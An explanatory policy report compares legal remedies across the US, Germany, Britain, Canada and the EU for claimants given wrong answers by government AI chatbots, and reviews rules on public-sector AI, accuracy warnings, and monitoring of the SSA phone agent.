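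DWP can choose to waive the debt, and a promise can help the claimant's case for a waiver. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court ruled that DWP had acted unlawfully by demanding more than £8,600 from a woman it had overpaid by mistake. When she questioned the payments, DWP assured her that she was entitled to them, which created a legitimate expectation. The man with savings has a weaker case because no official looked at his account and confirmed the payments.

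HMRC, the UK tax authority, applies a similar test to its wrong advice. Which? explains that the advice binds HMRC only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and if enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. If the test is not met, the taxpayer owes the tax and possibly a penalty. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to meet the test, mainly because the app shows users repeated reminders to check its answers.

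The parent who asked about Tax-Free Childcare was falsely told "You would still be eligible", which sounds clear and unconditional, and taking the pay rise would make him worse off. But the statement came from software run by GDS, not from HMRC. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that a police promise of special protection to a prisoner known as Bloggs 61 did not bind the Prison Service, because the police had no authority to make it. HMRC could make the same argument about the software's answer. The parent would reply that an official government app that draws on HMRC's own guidance appears to have HMRC's authority. I think fairness favours the parent, but no court has tested his argument.

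### Canada: an airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns an airline fare. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as explained on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. Moffatt paid for his flights and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

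In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, the statement was untrue, the airline had been careless in making it, he had reasonably relied on it, and he had lost money as a result. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

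Moffatt v. Air Canada, often cited as proof that organisations are responsible for what their chatbots tell people, is a useful example for companies but settles much less for public bodies. It is a small claims tribunal's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal could easily find a duty of care because Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. A government explaining a benefit to the whole population is in a different position, and Canadian courts also protect core policy decisions from negligence claims. An answer about a pension age is hardly a policy decision, but the government could argue that releasing the assistant was one.

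Air Canada was also free to give Moffatt the discount, whereas a minister can't pay a pension to a claimant who doesn't meet the conditions, whatever the chatbot said. In Canada, a legitimate expectation entitles a person only to a fair procedure, so the claimant could not use it to demand the pension itself.

A Canadian widow could rely instead on section 66(4) of the Canada Pension Plan, which deals with wrong advice directly. If the minister is satisfied that erroneous advice or an administrative error has denied someone a benefit, the minister must take the remedial action he or she considers appropriate to put that person where she would otherwise have been. The Old Age Security Act has a similar rule. This is close to the German remedy, and unlike the American rule it doesn't require the advice to come from an employee. Its weak point is that the minister must be "satisfied", so the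 widow has to convince the department that gave the advice. If it refuses, she can't appeal to the ordinary benefits tribunal and has to ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. Nobody seems to have tested whether an answer from AI Answers, the assistant on Canada's federal website, would count as "advice".

### What each system asks the claimant to prove

| Remedy | What the claimant must prove | Would a chatbot's answer count? |
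|---|---|---|
| US estoppel | No proof is enough if a statute denies the money | No |
| US misinformation rule | An SSA employee answered her specific request wrongly, so she did not apply | Doubtful |
| US overpayment waiver | She accepted the money because of wrong information from an official source | Probably |
| German restoration claim | The agency advised her wrongly, so she made a choice that lost her benefits | Probably, if it dealt with her own case |
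| German state liability | A person doing public work broke a duty deliberately or carelessly and caused a loss | Only through the people responsible for the tool |
| British legitimate expectation | A clear, unqualified promise, and serious unfairness in breaking it | Possibly, but not for the widow |
| British maladministration payment | Poor administration caused the loss | Possibly, at the department's discretion |
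| Canada Pension Plan, section 66(4) | Wrong advice denied her a benefit, to the minister's satisfaction | Untested |
| Canadian negligence | Duty of care, careless false statement, reasonable reliance and loss | Yes against an airline, untested for benefits |

The German system would serve the widow best because it gives her a right to a remedy without requiring her to show that an official was careless. The Canadian pension rule is meant to achieve the same result but gives the minister more discretion. In the United States, her claim would be strong if a person misinformed her but doubtful if a machine did. In Britain, she would depend on the goodwill of a department that may deny the mistake was its own.

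The systems divide differently when an answer omits information. Legitimate expectation is little use to a claimant who misses a deadline the answer left out, because the answer contained no promise. The American and German rules, however, both cover incomplete information.

Nearly all of these remedies require proof of what the answer was and what the claimant did because of it. The second is hard to prove because, if a widow never applied, the agency's files won't show whether she was told to wait or never thought of claiming.

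### Why a saved conversation matters

A saved conversation helps with both problems. It shows when she was considering a claim, what facts she gave and what the assistant replied. If the answer was incomplete, her question shows what it should have covered. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of his exchange. Without it, he would have had only his own account of an answer that the airline's website contradicted.

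A claimant who asks a chatbot can prove what she was told more easily than one who telephones, because she can save the whole conversation. A caller usually has only her memory and any note the employee made. But the law may give the chatbot user no remedy for a wrong answer, even if she has a complete record of it, whereas the caller may have a remedy but be unable to prove what she was told.

The widow can't count on the agency to keep the conversation. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat saves a user's history for 90 days, and GDS holds the logs for 12 months. If she asked at 60 and discovered the mistake at 62, both would be gone. Even within the 12 months, her conversation might be hard to find, because GDS stores the data separately from users' login identities. America.gov doesn't save conversations.

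A claimant should therefore save the whole exchange, including her own question, the date and any links, before she decides not to apply. A screenshot of only the answer is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what information the assistant had about her. A message sent at the time also helps. If she wrote to her sister, "they told me I have to wait until I'm 62", that would support her account of why she didn't claim, much as the neighbour's statement does under the American rule.

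Agencies could make this easier without keeping everyone's questions for years. The assistant could offer each user a dated, digitally signed copy of the exchange, which the agency could later confirm was genuine. The widow would keep the only copy and decide whether to show it to anyone.

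## Does a warning to check the source shift responsibility to the citizen?

A saved conversation also preserves any warning that came with the answer, and an agency can use that warning against the claimant. Several legal remedies depend on whether she relied on the answer reasonably, which is harder to show if she was warned to check it. A warning therefore probably shifts some of the risk to her. It should do so only if she could have found the mistake by checking, and many people who use these assistants probably could not.

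### What the warnings tell users

New users of GOV.UK Chat see three screens. The first explains what the assistant covers, the second warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources, and the third explains how the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses their conversations. Each answer links to its source pages. People must also accept the terms in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which include the sentence "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers."

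The pilot's transparency record from DSIT, the department that includes GDS, has an entry for human review. It describes users seeing which pages informed an answer and checking the answer against those pages, which makes the citizen the human reviewer.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs warns users of its chatbot that responses may include inaccurate information, according to FedScoop. It also tells them not to use the tool for emergencies or medical matters, and discourages them from entering details that identify them.

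America.gov's published notices deal mainly with privacy. Its FAQ page, quoted in Cameron's *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*, says that answers come from published government sources and that "you can review those sources yourself". This invites people to check but doesn't warn them that an answer may be wrong. Reports don't seem to mention any terms on who bears the risk of a wrong answer. At the launch, Joe Gebbia, who led the project, described the site as trained on "one official source of truth", which does little to encourage checking.

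### Complex law in simple answers

*Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) is the fullest study of how American agencies explain the law through software. The two law professors reviewed the tools of every federal agency and interviewed officials responsible for the most developed ones, but did not interview the people who used them. They concentrated on two tools. Emma, the immigration agency's chatbot, had answered more than 35 million enquiries. The Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, asks a fixed series of questions and then gives an answer.

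Both tools show what Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity", which occurs when the government presents complex law as clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or simplifying the law itself, such as by repealing an exception. For example, the tax assistant tells people who select "artificial teeth" that the expense is deductible, but leaves out further conditions in the law.

A benefits assistant could simplify the law by telling a claimant that she can get Universal Credit because her savings are below £16,000. That may be true, but savings above £6,000 normally reduce the payment. Official web pages simplify the law too, so a claimant who follows a link to one can catch a mistake that the assistant introduced but will not find an exception that the page omits.

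*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) draws on research from 2019 to 2023, and most of the tools it covers predate generative AI. Officials told the researchers that staff had vetted every answer in advance. One argued that the content could never be inaccurate, though the tool might pick the wrong topic. A generative assistant can invent a rule as well as oversimplify one, so its users need a warning more than Emma's did. However, GOV.UK Chat links to its sources, while none of the older tools cited the law behind their answers.

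A leaflet lists conditions and leaves the reader to apply them. An assistant that asks a widow's age and then tells her what "you" can claim seems to have applied them for her. Blank and Osofsky cite marketing research in which personalised messages influenced people more than generic ones. Benefits claimants may not behave like shoppers, but they may also trust a personal answer because they assume it takes account of every fact they entered.

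Some officials thought people didn't rely on the tools at all. In their view, the tools gave only general information, and reliance began when someone took a formal step, such as filling in a form. All agreed that users had no legal right to rely on the answers, even personalised ones. Yet one of them said the agency's tool had no general disclaimer telling users this. The IRS tool did state that its answers were not "written advice", but few taxpayers would understand from this that they might have no defence against a penalty.

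The officials also explained why the answers were so short. One said, "People don't read and they don't want a lot of content", and another said user tests had confirmed this. If they are right, a link to a long page of guidance will protect few users.

### The 2022 recommendation

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure, had commissioned the research. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) contains 20 recommendations. Those that bear most directly on warnings ask agencies to:

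- design the tools for accuracy, and have both their own and outside researchers evaluate them
- correct errors and reflect legal changes promptly, show the date of the last update, and keep a public archive that explains each change
- be open about the limits of an answer when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts
- let users obtain a written record of the conversation with the date and time
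- consider whether reliance in good faith should protect people from penalties or other consequences of breaking a rule, and announce the position prominently
- tell users, including in that written record, if the agency believes it can depart from what the tool told them.

ACUS's recommendations on reliance are weaker than what Blank and Osofsky themselves propose. ACUS asks agencies only to consider protecting users, so an agency could comply by prominently announcing that nobody may rely on its tool. Such a notice would be honest, but it would leave claimants no better protected.

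There are few public signs that agencies have followed ACUS's recommendations. Blank and Osofsky write that the IRS tool gave taxpayers no downloadable record until ACUS adopted the recommendations, which suggests the IRS acted on that point. ACUS listed the Social Security Administration (SSA) among the agencies that had introduced or piloted such tools, but SSA does not seem to have announced whether callers may rely on its phone agent. America.gov does not seem to have the public archive of changes that ACUS asked for.

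### Are the warnings fair?

One argument for accuracy warnings is that users in the Government Digital Service's pilots expected them and liked being able to check answers at source. GOV.UK Chat users also have a better chance of catching a mistake than helpline callers, who rarely get a link to the rule behind the answer. Another argument, which the US Supreme Court made in the Richmond case, is that agencies would give less advice if they had to pay for their mistakes.

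People often ask an assistant because they cannot work through the guidance themselves, so telling them to check the answer against that guidance gives them back the task they needed help with. Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, an English local authority, made a related complaint in a comment on a GDS blog post, writing that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining "why the product is not up to scratch".

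The risk also falls unevenly. Wealthier people can pay a lawyer to read the law itself, and sometimes to write an opinion that shields them from a penalty. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* points out that people who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to use automated tools and the least equipped to recognise an error. If a tool discourages them from claiming at all, they will probably never find out that they lost anything, whereas the agency may well tell them if a tool leads them to claim too much.

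Both sides make fair points, but the argument for warnings depends on people being able and willing to check.

### Do people check?

Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate warning page before the chat worked well enough. The team then put the warnings into a series of timed messages and asked users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. This was much higher than in earlier tests, although those had asked the question slightly differently.

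So about one person in five still didn't understand. For the app, the Government Digital Service has since condensed three introductory messages about the technology and its errors into one, but it does not seem to have published a new figure for how many people understand the shorter version.

Some users in the earlier research believed answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought only their own badly worded questions could cause errors, or that they would spot any inaccuracy. The last belief is especially hard to correct with a warning, because a person can accept that AI makes mistakes and still expect to notice them.

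GDS saw test users follow source links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. It analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot, but no figure for how often people opened a source seems to be public. Such a figure would overstate how often people check answers, since they also open links to apply for something or to read more. GDS also found that sources made answers seem credible, so a link may increase trust even among people who never open it.

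The closest evidence from benefits claimants is a small American study. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP, the food assistance scheme, and had been refused at least once. Each tried a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and instructed to base its answers on an official policy manual. The chatbot carried explicit disclaimers, and during the interviews the researchers stressed that it could make errors. Five of the ten still accepted its answers without further checking. One of the others wanted to find the official website and call the SNAP office to make sure.

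Trust also depended on who seemed to be behind the tool. Some participants felt safer with a government web address, while one said people might be more comfortable with a university or a local food bank. Jo and colleagues suggest that people who trust a system's sources may feel less need to verify its answers. This is a problem for official assistants because a government logo may make people less likely to follow the warning to check the source.

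Ten interviews can't establish how often claimants check, and these participants had no money at stake. Nine of them had degrees, so they may have found checking easier than many claimants would. But the result is consistent with the Los Angeles experiment, in which even experienced caseworkers followed most of the wrong suggestions.

Suppose 100 people get a wrong answer along with a warning to check the source. If 80 of them know that answers can be wrong, half of those open the source, and half of those notice the error, the warning protects 20 people. The first two shares are loosely based on the two studies and the third is a guess, so the true number could be quite different. Whatever the number, the warning protects only people who complete all three steps.

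### Penalties, debts and a middle course

A warning can still count against people who ignore it, so Which? doubts that an error by GOV.UK Chat would get a tax penalty overturned.

A British taxpayer who takes reasonable care but still makes a mistake on a return owes the tax, but normally no penalty for the inaccuracy. Someone who asked the assistant a clear question, opened the link and couldn't see that the answer was wrong has a decent argument that she took reasonable care, and a stronger one than someone who never opened the link. No tribunal seems to have ruled on either case.

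American taxpayers face a similar risk. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that they may owe a penalty for taking a position that an official tool advised. Blank and Osofsky propose two levels of protection. If a tool gives everyone the same statement, users who reasonably rely on it should be able to hold the agency to it. If the answer depends on facts that the user enters, it should not bind the agency, because people could enter false facts to get the answer they want. Reasonable reliance should still protect users from penalties.

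Many answers from a generative assistant would get only the second level of protection, which is of little use to most misinformed claimants. The widow who waited two years to claim, for example, faces no penalty but needs the agency to backdate her claim.

A reasonable compromise would be for the agency to bear the loss if the claimant honestly gave the relevant facts, kept the reply and had no particular reason to doubt it. The man with £20,000 in savings, for example, would keep the Universal Credit already paid if he had told the assistant about the savings, but the payments would stop once the agency corrected the mistake. If he had not mentioned the savings, he would have to repay the money, unless the assistant should have asked about them.

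This rule should define "relevant" carefully. GOV.UK Chat's terms forbid users to enter personal data, although Which? notes that they can include details such as salary. An agency can't fairly tell people to keep their details private and then reject their claims because they gave too few. It should expect only the facts the assistant asked for, or that an ordinary person would know to mention, and never a name or case number.

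A claimant could also rephrase a question until the assistant gave the answer he wanted, though the complete conversation would usually reveal this. People unused to technology may not save the conversation, which is another reason for the assistant to offer everyone a dated copy.

Under such a rule, a general notice that AI can make mistakes should count for little against the claimant, though a specific warning could fairly count for more. Suppose the assistant had told the parent earning £99,000 that Tax-Free Childcare has a £100,000 income limit and that he should include his savings interest before accepting a rise. If he ignored that, the loss would be largely his own responsibility. But an assistant can give such a warning only about a problem it has detected. When it confidently states a false rule, the claimant has only the general notice. The agency is better placed than the claimant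 to bear that loss because it can test thousands of answers and spread the cost of the remaining errors.

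## What do the rules on government AI require?

Whether an agency must test an assistant's answers and publish the results depends on the country and the tool. Most rules on government AI depend first on whether a tool influences a decision. They are much stricter for a system that helps decide claims than for one that only answers questions, even though a wrong answer can stop someone from ever making a claim.

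A pensions agency might use three tools: a public chatbot that explains the rules, a lookup tool that finds rules for caseworkers, and a summariser that condenses a claimant's medical file before a caseworker decides the claim.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists these systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, include survivors', sickness, unemployment and housing benefits among essential benefits but exclude tax remission. Families may therefore have less protection from a faulty system in a country that supports them through tax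 relief than in one that pays them a benefit.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which its provider defines. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so an agency can't avoid the high-risk class just by promising that a caseworker will make the final decision.

A listed system can still qualify for an exemption if it only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
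- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health or finances. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

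Whether the lookup tool is high-risk depends on what caseworkers are meant to ask it. If it only points them to the relevant law and internal guidelines, it probably counts as preparatory. A chatbot that reports facts from an application, such as the applicant's age, is also exempt if the caseworker must review them. But a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. A language model will answer all these questions in the same text box, so an agency that wants the exemption would be wise both to tell staff not to ask legal questions about individual claims and to block such questions.

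The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits if the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports first. It treats summaries of interviews similarly if the caseworker was present and can check them.

This is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which says that a system goes beyond a narrow procedural task if it sorts material into "useful" and "less useful". Every summariser does something like this when it leaves material out. In the invented example of the woman claiming Personal Independence Payment, the assistant in effect treated the sentence about her bad days as less useful, and she did not get the award as a result. How well the exemption works therefore depends on how closely the caseworker reads the original, and experiments on human review give reason to doubt that busy staff will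 read it closely. An agency also loses the exemption if it connects the summariser to a tool that recommends an outcome, because the draft treats the two as one system.

None of the draft's examples on public benefits is a chatbot for claimants, but the closest ones suggest that a chatbot giving general information is not high-risk. A system that matches people with support services and pre-fills their applications is not high-risk because it isn't meant to evaluate eligibility. A banking tool can also tell loan applicants how their answers might affect their chances without being high-risk. But a system that invites people to health screening is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. A chatbot that asks a widow's age and income and then tells her whether she qualifies looks more like the screening system, so it is debatable whether it is high-risk.

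### What high-risk status demands, and from when

A public body that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell claimants when it uses the system in their cases. Before first using the system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must also cover who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. Claimants significantly harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

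Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Duty under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
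| High-risk duties for benefits systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

An agency that introduces an eligibility tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. The European Parliament and Council also made the rights assessment easier by letting public bodies reuse parts of their data protection assessment and promising them a standard questionnaire.

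The pensions agency must support its staff's understanding of AI for all three tools, but under the amended law it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The public chatbot must also make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious, but this disclosure does not tell the widow how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency can automate such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when a law allows it, and with safeguards. None of the three tools is supposed to make decisions, but the rule may still apply to some of them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily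 on the score. By the same reasoning, a lookup tool's answer that an applicant is "not eligible" might count as a decision if caseworkers almost always follow it. No court seems to have ruled on this for a benefits assistant.

The public chatbot does not decide claims, so this rule does little for its users. Other data protection duties also apply, but they concern how personal data is handled. In Britain, for example, the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains that the app uses a code from the person's sign-in to group their questions into a conversation history, and a notice of this kind can be complete even if the chatbot's answers are wrong.

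Britain relaxed its version of the rule on automated decisions in a 2025 Act, though people can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene. In May 2026, the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend EU data protection law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### The American "high-impact" test

In the United States, the main rules on federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The interests it protects include access to important government services. As in the EU, a high-impact system remains in that category even if a human oversees it.

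An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before deployment in conditions close to real use
- assess its purpose, data, costs and possible effects, and have someone outside the project review the assessment
- monitor it for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- make sure that people can oversee it and step in
- give those it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal
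- consult users and the public, and take account of their feedback.

Agencies had a year to comply. Their chief AI officers can waive individual practices in writing and exempt small, time-limited pilots. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it can't properly reduce the system's risks. Agencies have lighter duties for other tools, mainly under the generative AI policy that each agency had to write on its own.

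The word "decisions" matters most for the public chatbot. If it covers a widow's own decision not to apply, a chatbot that tells her the wrong age could be high-impact. The more natural reading covers only the government's decisions, which would probably leave the chatbot outside the category.

### How the test fits the Social Security Administration's tools

The Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes an AI strategy, a compliance plan for M-25-21 and a downloadable inventory of its AI uses, all linked from its page on "super intelligence". The following describes how the test seems to apply, but each agency classifies its own tools, and SSA may have reached different conclusions.

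SSA's phone agent has the weakest case for high-impact status, for the same reason as the public chatbot. The classification still matters because testing and consultation are minimum practices for high-impact AI. In the letter posted by the Senate Finance Committee, senators complained that SSA had reportedly deployed the agent after limited pilot testing and without consulting key stakeholders. Even if the agent were high-impact, SSA might not have broken the rules, because the agent began in the same month as the memorandum, a year before agencies had to comply.

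The staff policy tool would probably fall outside the category as long as employees use it to find the rule and then apply the rule themselves. If they start asking it whether a particular person qualifies and adopt the answer, that answer starts to look like a principal basis for the decision.

The tool that SSA uses to analyse disability claimants' medical records is the hardest to classify. The Technology Modernization Fund calls it the Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation tool and describes upgrading it as part of improving how SSA decides disability claims. SSA could argue that the medical records are the basis for the decision and that the tool only helps staff find information in them. That argument is convincing if staff read the records, but if they mostly read what the tool selects, its output may in practice become a principal basis for the decision, whatever the official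 procedure is. SSA can't settle this without checking which documents staff open.

The classification also affects how much the public can learn. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable for agencies to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI separately. Agencies must always list high-impact uses individually, but for some off-the-shelf uses they only had to certify by 22 December 2025 that the uses exist. SSA's general staff chatbot, which Government Executive says is also meant to help with coding, might not need its own entry if it counts as an off-the-shelf product.

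SSA is also still working out how to prioritise its uses of AI. In its August 2026 request for ideas, it asked for models and case studies to help it decide, and for ways to stay in regular contact with other agencies about strategy (Social Security Administration, 2026).

### Britain's register and the entry for GOV.UK Chat

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has a public register of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. According to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the government announced in February 2024 that entries would become compulsory for central departments. The government only encourages other public bodies to take part. A GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, listed 155 entries in mid-2026.

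A tool belongs in the register if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it deals directly with the public. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives an example of each: a system that scores people to help determine their eligibility for benefits, and a chatbot on a council's website that answers individual queries. The register therefore covers the public chatbot, even though it makes no decisions. It would probably also cover the summariser, but it might not cover the lookup tool if caseworkers only use it to find general rules.

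The GOV.UK Chat entry, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) published on 7 October 2025, describes the technology in detail. It lists Anthropic as the supplier, describes the company's role as advice and engineering support, and gives the procurement route as the "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle". The senior responsible owner is the director of products and services, a suitably senior post. GDS completed a data protection assessment, a security design review and an IT health check in September 2025.

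The entry is much less informative about wrong answers. It lists only two risks, users tricking the assistant into misbehaving and inaccurate responses. GDS wrote that the current version's accuracy is "beating industry standards", but didn't name the standards or give a score. The test questions and ideal answers are not public either. Under "previous process", GDS wrote that there was no comparable one, although people have long been able to phone departments with the same questions. Readers can't tell from the entry how often the assistant is wrong, or whether it does better than the departments' phone lines.

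The entry also covers only the app pilot, and GDS does not seem to have updated it since opening the assistant to all app users. GDS has published accuracy figures elsewhere, so this looks more like neglect than secrecy. But the pilot ended a year ago, so the entry is of little use to a claimant or a journalist.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or support the officials who make them. Before using one, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score puts the system on one of four levels. Requirements such as outside review increase with the level, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. The directive probably covers the summariser, and the lookup tool too if it applies rules to a particular claim.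 A chatbot that only gives the public general information probably falls outside it.

Separate Canadian guidance on generative AI treats a public chatbot as riskier than drafting an email to a colleague, but it has no comparable system of levels. In late 2025, Canada also launched a public register of more than 400 AI systems, which makes it easier to find out that a tool exists.

Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. The statement must identify uses where the public may deal directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without a human in between. Like the British register, the statement covers the public chatbot, but it describes the agency's use of AI in general and need not include the accuracy of any one tool. A newer version of the policy adds impact assessments for riskier uses.

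| Rules | Public chatbot | Staff lookup tool | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI, probably not high-risk | High-risk if it answers legal questions about a person's claim | Exempt if the caseworker must review the originals |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably not high-impact | Probably not high-impact if staff apply the rule themselves | High-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision |
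| British register | Needs an entry | May not need one | Probably needs one |
| Canadian directive | Probably not covered | Covered if it applies rules to a person's claim | Probably covered |

### An answer that nobody can appeal

The strictest duties therefore protect people who already have some protection. Suppose a widow applies for a pension and a chatbot wrongly tells her caseworker that she is too young. In the EU, that chatbot is high-risk. The caseworker might notice the mistake, and if not, the widow can appeal against the refusal. Now suppose the agency's public chatbot tells her the same thing before she applies. Under the draft guidelines, that chatbot may well not be high-risk. No caseworker sees the answer, and she has no decision to appeal against and no right to an explanation.

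One reason for drawing the line at decisions is that a decision binds the claimant, while she is free to ignore a chatbot, ask someone else or apply anyway. Decisions are also easier to regulate because the agency keeps a record of each one. And if every source of official information had to meet high-risk standards, agencies would need a rights assessment even for a leaflet. However, a chatbot differs from a leaflet because it can tell a particular widow that she can't claim.

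A stronger objection to heavier duties is that they could delay tools that are better than the existing service. If a helpline gets 70% of answers right, a chatbot would get 90% right, and 50,000 questions a month would move from one to the other, then each month of delay means 10,000 more wrong answers. The EU's experience supports this worry. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the late arrival of standards and supervisors had made compliance more burdensome than expected. If an agency waited for the full high-risk system to be ready before releasing a pensions chatbot, its callers would have to rely on the existing helpline for years.

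But this argument assumes that the agency knows the chatbot is better. If its true accuracy were 60%, releasing it would add 5,000 wrong answers a month. The agency can find out only by testing, which is a small part of what high-risk status requires. If grading an answer takes five minutes, grading 3,000 takes 250 hours, so five experts could finish in under two weeks, though writing the expected answers would take longer. That is a short delay for a service that may answer millions of questions.

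A sensible rule would add a lighter set of duties for assistants that tell the public about benefits. Before wide release, an agency would have to test the assistant on each main benefit, compare it with the existing service and publish the results, including the rate of serious errors. The rest of the high-risk requirements would apply only if the tool also influenced decisions. The lighter duties would apply whenever an answer could lead someone to give up a claim or miss a deadline, even if the agency describes the tool as providing only general information.

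## What monitoring, correction and access to a person are needed after launch?

Testing before release covers the questions testers thought of, under the rules in force at the time. After launch, people ask other questions, the rules change, and the agency has to find the assistant's wrong answers and the people who received them. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) phone agent, the largest example in social security, has been live for 20 months, and SSA does not seem to have published how often the agent answers correctly.

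### The SSA phone agent from 2024 to now

SSA moved its national number to a new cloud-based phone platform in August 2024. *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, by KFF Health News, reports that staff developed and tested a phone bot under President Biden but did not release it. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, said they first wanted to clean up the policy and regulation data behind it so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. She was criticising her successors, so she is not a neutral witness, but she identified a specific piece of unfinished work.

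The Trump administration put the bot on the national line in April 2025 and planned to extend it to field offices by August. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official, said a former executive had told her that the agency loaded standard answers without adapting them to individual situations, and was monitoring how well they worked. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called early on to ask how to prevent overpayments to his son. The bot kept giving him stock answers to questions he hadn't asked. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only when the bot malfunctioned.

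In June 2025 four senators wrote to SSA after hearing that its phone bot answered questions callers hadn't asked and hung up too early. In the letter, which the Senate Finance Committee posted, they asked how the bot determines that it has answered a question before it disconnects, how SSA measures its success, and what SSA had measured before extending it to field offices. SSA does not seem to have published its replies. In July SSA said the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls.

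On some of the 25 or so test calls AARP made that autumn, the bot could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits. Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who asked whether SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot replied with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. AARP calls its test unscientific, and 25 calls are too few to estimate an error rate.

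The fullest official account of the bot is *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit that the SSA Office of the Inspector General conducted at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. It describes the bot as answering 74 frequently asked questions. The bot may therefore use AI mainly to interpret what callers say and then choose a stored answer, although Dama and others call it generative AI. That would fit the complaints that it answered the wrong question.

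The auditors found that the published phone figures of the Social Security Administration (SSA) were accurate and that service had improved during the year, as SSA announced in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). They checked SSA's counts and waiting times, but not whether the bot's answers were right. SSA told them that it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems. This is good practice, but the auditors reported no results from those reviews.

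Between July and September 2025, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists who help people claim disability benefits for *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (2026). Callers now had to tell a bot why they were calling, and it often misunderstood them. After a few weeks, many of the specialists had learned which word to repeat until the bot put them through to a person. One lawyer called the system "pretty manageable" for that reason.

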